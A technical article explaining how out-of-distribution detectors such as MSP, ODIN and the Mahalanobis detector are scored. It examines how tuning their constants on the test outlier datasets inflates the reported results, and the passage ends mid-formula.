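# Tuning out-of-distribution detectors on the outliers they are tested on

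## How an outlier detector is scored and where tuning enters

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Data from the same source as the classifier's training set is in-distribution (ID) data, and inputs from anywhere else are outliers. Nobody can collect every possible outlier, so researchers test with existing image collections, called outlier datasets. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, might be tested on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, or LSUN, which contains images of scenes.

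Many detectors contain constants that must be set, and the natural way to set them is to try several values on some outliers and keep the best. From 2017 on, the developers of leading image detectors did this with images from the same outlier dataset they used for testing. Their published results therefore describe detectors already tuned to the outliers in the test, whereas a detector in real use will encounter outliers that nobody picked. How much this tuning contributes to a reported score varies between detectors, depending on how each one computes its score.

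### From logits to a score

A classifier has no output for "none of these", so it divides 100% of its probability among the classes it was trained on, whatever the picture. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, ran unfamiliar images through several popular networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and got high probabilities for arbitrary classes. They doubt that adding a class for everything else would work outside simple problems, because a finite training set cannot capture the diversity of such a class, and the network would have to be much larger to represent it.

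The false confidence comes partly from the arithmetic of the last step. The final layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any positive or negative value. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_N into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_N))

Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the total of 158.5 gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Because the exponential magnifies small leads, raising the dog logit from 5 to 7 lifts the probability of dog to 99.1%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the network can assign a high probability to one class even when the evidence for every class is weak. For example, logits of −5, −8 and −9 also give dog a probability of 93.6%.

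Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. This probability is useless as a measure of confidence, but it can serve as a warning signal because real digits usually get a higher one. Their detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the largest class probability as the image's score, 0.936 for the dog photograph above, and flags the image if the score falls below a threshold. A higher score means that the image is more likely in-distribution. (Some papers flip the sign.) According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this work coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and started the practice of reusing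 existing datasets as outliers. MSP has no constant to tune apart from the threshold, so it is a useful baseline for detectors that do.

### Two measures

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector. If ID images outnumber outliers a hundred to one, a detector that flags nothing is right 99% of the time. Most papers use two other metrics instead.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier, with a tie counting as half. If four ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three outliers score 0.97, 0.70 and 0.50, the ID image scores higher in eight of the twelve possible ID-outlier pairs, so the AUROC is 66.7%. Chance gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

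FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as in-distribution (ID) when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. If the two lowest scores among twenty ID images are 0.55 and 0.62, a threshold of 0.62 accepts nineteen of the twenty. If three out of ten outliers score 0.62 or more, FPR95 is 30%. Some papers instead report the share of outliers the detector rejects, called the TNR at 95% TPR, which here would be 70%.

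AUROC and FPR95 can disagree badly. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) ran MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise as the outliers. AUROC was a respectable 81.8%, but FPR95 was 95.4%. Most photographs scored higher than most noise images, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the photographs also accepted nearly all the noise.

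FPR95 also has a second definition. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), some studies fix the share of outliers caught at 95% and report how many ID inputs the detector wrongly rejects. The benchmark paper *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats outliers as the positive class, which leads to this definition. FPR95 figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable. AUROC avoids this problem because it is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

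MSP did well on these measures at first. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 network against photographs of scenes. Their MNIST network reached 90% against the same noise that it labelled with 91% confidence, and 85% against notMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces. Liang and colleagues later trained a network of the same design to a lower error rate (0.66% instead of 1.69%) and got 97.2% on notMNIST with the same detector. Even a detector with nothing to tune can score differently on different networks, so a comparison between two detectors means little unless both use the same network.

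Harder tests leave detectors more room to improve. Benchmarks now separate near-OOD data, which closely resembles the ID data, from far-OOD data, which plainly differs from it. Zhang and colleagues report that MSP's AUROC was 88.0% on near-OOD data and 90.7% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, and 76.0% and 85.2% for ImageNet. Far-OOD data isn't always easier to detect, however. For CIFAR-100, MSP scored 80.3% on near-OOD data and 77.8% on far-OOD data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show nothing from its 1,000 classes. MSP's FPR95 on these pictures ranged from 70.5% to 85.8% across eight networks, some of them very large.

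### The threshold and the constants behind the ranking

Researchers have tried to close that gap with more elaborate scores, and more elaborate scores bring constants. It matters which kind of constant.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 requires a threshold tuned on outliers. AUROC does not use a threshold, and for FPR95, Rozumnyi and colleagues set it at the 5th percentile of the ID scores, which can be computed without outliers. Moving the threshold changes how many images the detector flags, but not how it ranks them. The threshold can depend on outliers when an evaluation grades the detector's final yes-or-no decisions. Shafaei and colleagues measure accuracy on equal numbers of ID images and outliers. They choose the MSP threshold that best separates ID images from one set of outliers, so in this evaluation even MSP has one constant that depends on outliers.

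Hyperparameters, the constants that developers set by search, are a different matter, because many of them change the order in which images rank. Dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax is a simple case. Take two images in a three-class problem. In image P the top logit leads the other two by 2 and by 10; in image Q it leads both by 3. With T = 1 the MSP score is 0.88 for P and 0.91 for Q. With T = 10 the scores are 0.46 and 0.40, and the order has switched. (With only two classes it never could, since the score would depend on a single lead that T shrinks in the same proportion for every image.)

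T = 10 is the better choice if P is the ID image and Q the outlier, and T = 1 is better if they are the other way round. The formula alone can't determine which T is better, because that depends on what the outliers look like. Anyone who chooses T by trying it on outliers is therefore using information about those outliers.

### Four ways to choose a constant

Four practices for choosing hyperparameters differ in how much information about the test outliers reaches the detector.

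The loosest way to choose settings is to use the same images that the detector is scored on. If enough settings are tried, one will fit the chance features of that sample. The practice can be used honestly to give competitors a deliberate advantage. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, set the constants of four rival detectors on the test sets so that nobody could accuse them of holding the rivals back.

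Same-dataset tuning is stricter. The researcher splits an outlier dataset, chooses the constants on one part and tests on the other, then repeats this for each outlier dataset. ODIN, introduced by Liang and colleagues, was the first well-known detector tuned this way. By 2019 most methods were tuned on outliers from the same dataset they were tested on, according to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019). Zhang and colleagues do not distinguish this from choosing the constants on the test images. They call both a leak of information that makes results overoptimistic, and they include ODIN among their examples.

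Textbooks recommend splitting the data, and the split does catch a constant that merely suits a few hundred particular images, because it will do worse on the images held back. But every picture in SVHN shows a house number, so a constant that happens to suit house numbers will do well on the held-back images whether or not it suits anything else. The shared trait need not be the subject of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues dropped one widely used version of LSUN because shrinking the photographs had left visible artefacts, and a detector tuned on half of that set could learn to spot the artefacts and find them again in the other half. Lee and Kang make the general point that held-out images rule out memorising individual images, but not learning which dataset the images come from.

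Textbook splitting assumes that future data will resemble the data at hand, which is reasonable for ID images but doubtful for outliers. The assumption does hold for some outliers, such as those from a factory camera with one known fault that produces one known kind of bad picture, and the same-dataset figure is then the right one to quote. Some recent work also still chooses settings by outlier type. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which tests detectors on ink marks and other artefacts in medical images, selects for each type of artefact the settings with the best average result on that type. The paper also shows that the choice of settings can matter a lot, since red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers of the network, but not at some others.

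In cross-dataset tuning, the researcher chooses the constants on one or more outlier datasets and tests on a different one, so the constants are chosen without knowing which kind of outlier the test will contain. Shafaei and colleagues argue for this because a detector can overfit to the difference between the ID data and one particular set of outliers, and only a third dataset will reveal it. But the method adds an arbitrary choice of which dataset to tune on. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several current detectors on one outlier dataset after another, and FPR95 on the same test data varied so much that the ranking of the detectors could change. Averaging over many pairs of datasets is therefore safer than relying on a single cross-dataset result.

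Outlier-free tuning, the strictest practice, uses no real outlier images. The constants come from ID data or from artificial stand-ins such as noise, and some detectors have no constants to tune. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) objects to one such procedure because the ID images used to choose the constants were also used as the ID half of the test, which may have inflated the result. A constant chosen without outliers may also be a bad one, in which case the lower score is accurate but the detector is worse than it needed to be.

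### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A detector has one constant with three possible settings, and there are two outlier datasets, A and B. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Setting | FPR95 on A | FPR95 on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 21 |

Tuning on images from A gives setting 1, and tuning on images from B gives setting 3. Same-dataset tuning therefore uses setting 1 for the test on A and setting 3 for the test on B. The paper reports 10% on A and 12% on B, an average of 11%. Cross-dataset tuning swaps the settings, and the same detector on the same network then gets 30% on A and 40% on B, an average of 35%.

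Holding out images does not reduce a gap of this size. Rozumnyi and colleagues give the standard error of an FPR95 of p, measured on n outliers, as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is just under one percentage point for a rate of 10% on 1,000 images. Random differences between two halves of A therefore change the FPR95 by about a point, while switching between A and B raises it by 20 points in one direction and 28 in the other.

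No single detector achieves the 11% average, either. The 10% comes from a detector with setting 1 and the 12% from a detector with setting 3, and a user can install only one of them. The best average for any fixed setting is 20%, with setting 2. A procedure that happened to choose setting 2 without using outliers would score 15% and 25%. In a published table, it would look much worse than the same-dataset result, but it would give a better detector for someone who expects both kinds of outlier.

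Same-dataset and cross-dataset tuning give different results here only because A and B have different best settings. If the figures for B had been 12, 25 and 40, setting 1 would have been best for both datasets, and both kinds of tuning would have given 10% for A and 12% for B.

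## ODIN: temperature and perturbation chosen for each outlier dataset

In *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), later revised and retitled *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN, short for out-of-distribution detector for neural networks. ODIN works with any trained classifier without changing its weights. It modifies MSP by dividing the logits by a temperature T and by changing the image slightly before scoring it. A constant, ε (epsilon), sets the size of that change. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each outlier dataset they tested on.

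### The detector step by step

ODIN scores an image x in four steps.

1. The network computes the logits f_1(x), …, f_N(x). The class with the largest logit is the predicted class, ŷ.
2. The detector divides every logit by T and applies softmax. The probability of the predicted class is S(x; T) = exp(f_ŷ(x)/T) / (exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_N(x)/T)).
3. The detector computes the gradient of log S, which tells it whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower S. It then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises S: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
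4. The network processes the changed image x̃, and the largest softmax probability at temperature T is the score. The detector accepts the image if the score is above a threshold δ and flags it otherwise.

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so a value that strongly affects S moves as far as one that barely affects it. ODIN takes this step to raise S. Liang and colleagues took the idea from adversarial attacks, which use a similar step in the opposite direction to lower the probability of the correct class until the network makes a mistake.

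With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN is identical to MSP. The user can still classify the original image, so ODIN does not affect the classifier's accuracy. ODIN is slower than MSP because each image needs a gradient computation and a second run through the network.

### What a large temperature does

In the earlier example, image P, whose top logit leads the other two by 2 and by 10, overtook image Q, whose top logit leads both by 3, when T rose from 1 to 10. Liang and colleagues explain this kind of reversal with a Taylor expansion. Write d_i for the lead of the top logit over logit i. When d_i/T is small, exp(−d_i/T) is approximately 1 − d_i/T + d_i²/(2T²), and the score becomes

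S ≈ 1 / (N − (1/T) Σ d_i + (1/(2T²)) Σ d_i²)

U1 is the average of the N − 1 leads, and U2 is the average of their squares. The score rises with U1 and falls with U2, but U2 is divided by an extra factor of T. As T grows, the U2 term becomes negligible and the ranking depends on U1 alone.

For P, U1 is 6 and U2 is 52. For Q, they are 3 and 9. At T = 1,000, the scores are 0.33467 for P and 0.33400 for Q. Both are very close to 1/3, the value a three-class softmax approaches for every image as T increases. They exceed 1/3 by 0.00133 and 0.00067, a two-to-one ratio that matches the ratio of the U1 values. These scores are useless as probabilities, but the detector uses only their order.

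At T = 1 the leads are too large for the approximation to hold, and the class closest to the top class lowers its probability the most. The class that trails by 2 in P lowers the top probability more than the two classes that trail by 3 in Q do together.

Whether this makes a better detector depends on the logits of ID images and outliers. In a DenseNet (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that ID images tended to have a larger U1 than outliers and, among images with the same U1, a larger U2. In their example, a dog photograph had a cat logit close behind its dog logit, and far lower logits for car and truck. An image from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had one large logit and the rest close together. The dog is like P and the outlier is like Q. The high cat logit lowers the dog's MSP score, and a high temperature removes this effect.

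Liang and colleagues also prove that with ε = 0 the detector's error rate approaches a constant as T goes to infinity, and that this constant depends on the network's outputs only through U1. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the results hardly changed above T = 100. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise describes ODIN as insensitive to T once T is large enough for the approximation to hold. Using outliers to choose between T = 500 and T = 1,000 therefore leaks almost no information about them, but using them to choose between 1 and 1,000 can leak more.

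### What the perturbation adds

For a small step, the change in log S is the sum over all pixel values of the gradient times the movement. Every movement is ε in the direction of the gradient, so every term is positive, and

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The perturbation raises the score of every image, and it raises it most for images with large gradients. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ID images tended to have larger gradients than most outliers, even when Liang and colleagues compared images with equal softmax scores. The step therefore lifts ID images further than outliers and widens the gap between them. If ε is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

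Combining the two expansions gives a simple description of ODIN. At a large T, log S equals a constant plus a multiple of U1, so ODIN ranks images approximately by

U1(x) + ε · ‖∇U1(x)‖₁

The temperature no longer appears, and ε is the weight on the gradient term. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an ID image and an outlier both have a U1 of 6, and that their gradient norms are 1,000 and 500. With ε = 0.0014, the sums used to rank them are 7.4 and 6.7, so the detector can separate them. If the outlier has the larger gradient norm, the same ε ranks it above the ID image, and ε = 0 would be better. The best ε therefore depends on the outliers' gradients, which a user doesn't know in advance.

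### A separate search for each outlier dataset

Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 random images from each outlier dataset. On these images they tried 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They tested the detector on the remaining images, about 9,000 per dataset, and repeated the search for each dataset. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which describes a way to choose the perturbation size without outliers, the original method uses a separate perturbation size for each outlier dataset in the benchmark.

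The criticism that Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on its test set is correct in that the tuning and test images came from the same dataset, but no image was used for both. With only two constants to tune, there was little risk of memorising individual images anyway. When they varied the size of the tuning set from 200 to 2,000 images, FPR95 stabilised at about 1,000 images.

The table shows how much the chosen value of ε depended on the outlier dataset, both for the DenseNet and for Wide ResNet-28-10, another type of image network. "Cropped" datasets contain small patches cut from larger pictures, and "resized" ones contain whole pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. iSUN is another collection of scenes, also shrunk.

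| Outlier dataset | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
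| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven datasets led to an ε of 0.0014, and cropped LSUN led to no perturbation. By the argument above, the step must raise the scores of cropped LSUN images at least as much as those of ID images on that network. But for the networks trained on CIFAR-100, cropped LSUN led to the largest ε in the column, so the effect of the step depends on both the outliers and the network.

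An outlier dataset's distance from the ID data doesn't predict its ε either. Liang and colleagues measured this distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two sets of images. Cropped TinyImageNet and cropped LSUN are nearly the same distance from CIFAR-100 (0.41 and 0.43), but on the DenseNet the ε for cropped LSUN is almost twice as large.

The temperatures varied less. The search picked T = 1,000 for every outlier dataset when the ID data was CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it picked 1,000 for the five photographic datasets and 1 for both kinds of noise. The first version of the paper suggests that this difference matters. In that version, Liang and colleagues fixed T at a large value in advance and searched only for ε. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, ODIN then accepted 99.8% of the uniform noise and 100.0% of the Gaussian noise as in-distribution.

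When the search included T, ODIN detected noise well on a closely related network, a DenseNet that Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes. The search again picked T = 1 for noise. FPR95 was 0.9% on uniform noise and 1.2% on Gaussian noise, compared with 100.0% and 98.5% for MSP. The comparison between the two networks is loose because they had different training data. Still, it suggests that choosing T on photographs and then testing on noise could give very poor results, and that tuning and testing on the same outlier dataset hid this.

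### The headline result

The abstract reports that ODIN reduces FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. These figures are for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, with cropped TinyImageNet images as outliers. AUROC rose less, from 95.3% to 99.1%, because the MSP baseline already ranked most pairs correctly.

The DenseNet was also a favourable network for ODIN. On the same outliers, Wide ResNet-28-10 went from 38.9% to 23.4%, and the smaller Wide ResNet-40-4 went from 49.8% to 36.7%. Classification accuracy does not explain the difference, since Wide ResNet-28-10 had a lower error rate on CIFAR-10 than the DenseNet (3.7% against 4.8%).

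ODIN did far worse on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 DenseNet improved from 57.1% to 47.2%. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a CIFAR-100 DenseNet barely improved, from 81.8% to 81.4%.

The network trained on 80 classes showed the contrast most clearly. With the other 20 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, whereas on cropped TinyImageNet it fell from 72.9% to 22.7%. Liang and colleagues show the logits for an apple, which belonged to the 80 classes, and a red pepper, which did not. The two sets of logits are very similar, with the second and third largest close to the largest in both, so even well-tuned values of T and ε can do little to separate the two images.

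### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Liang and colleagues checked whether a temperature and perturbation chosen on one outlier dataset also work on others. They tuned ODIN on each of the seven outlier datasets in turn, tested every version on all seven, and concluded that the choice of tuning outliers appears unimportant. Their appendix gives the full results for two CIFAR-10 networks, so readers can check this conclusion against the numbers.

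On the DenseNet, FPR95 is identical to the same-dataset result in 30 of the 42 combinations in which the tuning and test datasets differ. This is because six of the seven datasets led to the same setting, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014, so tuning on iSUN instead of Gaussian noise, for example, produces the same detector. The results therefore include only two versions of ODIN, which the next table compares with MSP. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

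| Test outliers | MSP | ODIN, ε = 0 | ODIN, ε = 0.0014 | Tuned on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 23.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 12.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
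| Average | 31.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

(The paper's main results have the two MSP figures for noise the other way round, which makes no difference to the averages.)

Cropped LSUN is involved in all 12 results that change. Tuning ODIN on any other dataset raises FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 8.1% to 13.8%. Tuning on cropped LSUN raises FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, and on resized LSUN from 4.8% to 10.4%. Both LSUN datasets come from the same 10,000 pictures, so the choice between cropping and shrinking them was enough to change the best setting.

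Averaged over all 42 combinations, FPR95 is 5.9% with cross-dataset tuning and 4.4% with same-dataset tuning. The gap is 1.4 points before rounding, or about 5% of the 27.2-point gain over MSP. The headline reduction from 34.7% to 4.3% also mostly holds. Tuning on any of five of the other six datasets gives the same 4.3%, and tuning on cropped LSUN gives 6.6%, still far below 34.7%.

The table also shows how much each constant contributes. Raising the temperature to 1,000, with no perturbation, lowers the average from 31.6% to 8.2%. Adding a perturbation of 0.0014 on every dataset lowers it to 5.2%, and choosing ε separately for each dataset lowers it by less than one more percentage point. Most of ODIN's advantage on this network therefore came from the temperature, whose exact value hardly matters, which is why the advantage transfers so well.

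Wide ResNet-28-10 is a harder test because the search picked six different values of ε. The next table is sorted by ε, with T = 1,000 throughout. It leaves out the noise datasets as test outliers because FPR95 on them never exceeded 0.4%.

| ODIN tuned on | ε | TinyImageNet, cropped | TinyImageNet, resized | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 27.1 | 32.9 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
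| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0005 | 23.4 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 18.9 | 21.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0006 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 17.6 | 21.9 |
| iSUN | 0.0008 | 24.1 | 25.8 | 28.9 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0011 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
| Either kind of noise | 0.0014 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 29.7 | 19.1 | 22.8 |
| No tuning (MSP) | – | 38.9 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 40.6 |

Here the average FPR95 over all seven test datasets is 15.7% with same-dataset tuning and 17.9% with cross-dataset tuning, compared with 28.1% for MSP. The gap of 2.3 points is 18% of the gain over MSP from same-dataset tuning. If noise is excluded from both tuning and testing, the gap is 3.1 points out of a gain of 17.1, again 18%.

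The loss is uneven across datasets. On cropped LSUN, same-dataset tuning improves on MSP by 13.2 points, but tuning on another dataset improves on it by only 5.7 points on average, so more than half of the reported gain disappears. (The 31.3 in that column may be a misprint, since it is higher than the results for both neighbouring values of ε, but the average without it is almost the same.) Among the other four photographic datasets, the choice of tuning dataset makes little difference, with an average gap of 0.5 points.

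So the remark is reasonable for the DenseNet's average, but it is wrong about cropped LSUN on both networks and understates the overall effect on the Wide ResNet. ODIN still beats MSP in every comparison on photographic datasets, regardless of which dataset was used to choose the constants.

Several of the seven datasets are also similar to each other. Two are versions of TinyImageNet, two are versions of LSUN, iSUN contains scenes, as LSUN does, and two are noise. Three of the five photographic datasets consist of shrunken pictures, which may share artefacts of the shrinking. None of the seven is near-OOD. A test of transfer among such similar datasets is likely to overestimate transfer in general.

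Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, where tuning on every outlier dataset gave T = 1,000. The tables therefore don't show what happens when the best temperature differs between datasets. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet would have been a more demanding test, because tuning it on photographs and on noise gave temperatures at opposite ends of the range.

### ODIN on a wider range of outliers

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, ran ODIN with a different network, a ResNet-34, on 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets. The pairs include near-OOD ones, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as celebrity faces from CelebA. They compared a fixed setting, T = 1,000 and ε = 0, with whichever of 44 settings had the highest AUROC on each pair. They didn't hold out any images when choosing the setting, so the results show roughly the most that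 tuning could achieve.

Their tables give an average AUROC of 88.4% for MSP, 88.5% for ODIN with the fixed setting and 90.7% for ODIN with the best settings. Without tuning on outliers, ODIN loses nearly all of its average lead over MSP, compared with 5% and 18% in Liang and colleagues' own tables.

Part of the difference arises because the two papers make different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compare tuning on the right outliers with tuning on the wrong ones, whereas Tajwar and colleagues compare tuning on the right outliers with not tuning at all. The second comparison includes the effect of a poor default as well as any inflation. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the best setting was T = 10 and ε = 0.005 for both resized TinyImageNet and resized LSUN. Tuning on either dataset would therefore have given the best setting for the other and kept the whole improvement of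 about 7 points over the fixed setting. But with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the best setting was T = 1,000 and ε = 0, so tuning on far-OOD data would have given the wrong constants for near-OOD data.

The improvement is also concentrated in three of the 16 pairs, which account for about four-fifths of the total. All three use the CIFAR-100 network, with SVHN, TinyImageNet or LSUN as the outliers. The largest gain was on SVHN, where AUROC rose from 81.2% to 96.2%. In eight of the other pairs, tuning changed AUROC by at most 0.1 points. A researcher could therefore make tuning look essential or irrelevant by choosing which pairs to report.

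A high temperature can make detection worse. With CelebA as the outliers for CIFAR-10, AUROC was 74.3% for MSP but 67.6% for ODIN with the fixed setting. Tuning raised ODIN's AUROC to 72.5%, still below MSP. This is odd because the grid includes T = 1 and ε = 0, which is MSP, so the best setting should do at least as well. The discrepancy might arise because the published figures are averages over three runs, while the published constants come from the last run. It is a reason to treat small differences in these tables with some caution.

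The best ε for a given pair of datasets also changed with the amount of training data. Tajwar and colleagues trained a second set of networks on 10% of the data. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best ε went from 0 to 0.05, and tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 55.5%, barely above chance, to 93.5%. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN at T = 1,000, the best ε for each amount of training data worked very poorly for the other. They conclude that there is no principled way to set ε without outliers and that an arbitrary positive value can make ODIN worse than MSP, so their fixed setting has no perturbation.

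Other papers set ODIN's constants differently. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used ODIN to test a new way of training classifiers, and chose its constants from a coarser grid using a validation set. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) uses T = 1,000 throughout, with ε = 0 for ImageNet, where perturbation brought no further improvement, and ε = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper attributes 0.004 to Liang and colleagues, but that is the top of their search range. The largest value they chose for any network was 0.0038, and for CIFAR-10 they never chose more than 0.0016.

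## The Mahalanobis detector: layer weights fitted to known outliers

ODIN has two constants to tune, and the exact value of one hardly matters. The Mahalanobis detector has more, and a small classifier trained on outliers sets most of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from those of the training images, and ignores the logits. It beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, ID data and outliers that they tested. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, described it as the new standard for pre-trained classifiers.

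### The distance

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, which the next layer takes as input. The penultimate layer produces the last such list before the logits. In the 34-layer ResNet that Lee and colleagues used, this list has 512 numbers. Write f(x) for the features of image x. The detector needs two things from the n training images:

- the mean μ_k of the features in each class k
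- one covariance matrix C, which describes how features vary around the mean of their own class, pooled over all classes: C = (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(f(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, where y_i is the class of image i

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = −min_k (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

Multiplying by the inverse of C scales each deviation relative to how much the training images vary in that direction. For example, a network might have only two features and two classes. The four dog images have features (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), so their mean is (0, 0). The four truck images form the same pattern around a mean of (10, 0). Around these means, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance is therefore the squared difference in the first feature divided by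 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

A test image at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25 from the dogs and 49/4 = 12.25 from the trucks, so its score is −2.25. An image at (0, 2) has squared distances of 4/0.25 = 16 and 25 + 16 = 41, so its score is −16. The second image is closer to the dog mean in ordinary distance (2 versus 3), but it is more likely to be an outlier because the second feature barely varies among training images.

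Nothing so far requires outliers. The shared covariance is partly a practical necessity, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a 512-by-512 covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse. When *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) gave each class its own covariance, detection on CIFAR-100 became much worse.

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities with exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But the converse doesn't hold, since other feature distributions can produce the same probabilities. Kamoi and Kobayashi also consider the shared covariance implausible.

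They propose instead that the detector succeeds because it uses feature directions that contribute little to classification. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the nine directions in which the features vary most were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. For detecting SVHN, however, the 503 directions alone reached an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the nine and 93.9% for all 512. Similarly, the second feature in the example above exposes the outlier even though it cannot separate dogs from trucks.

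### The two parts that use outliers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first perturbs the input as ODIN does, but to raise M instead of the softmax score: x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇M(x)). They chose ε from 11 values between 0 and 0.2.

The second refinement combines several layers. The detector computes means, a covariance and a distance score at the end of each block of the network, with a separate perturbation for each. The final score is a weighted sum:

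α_1 M_1 + α_2 M_2 + … + α_L M_L

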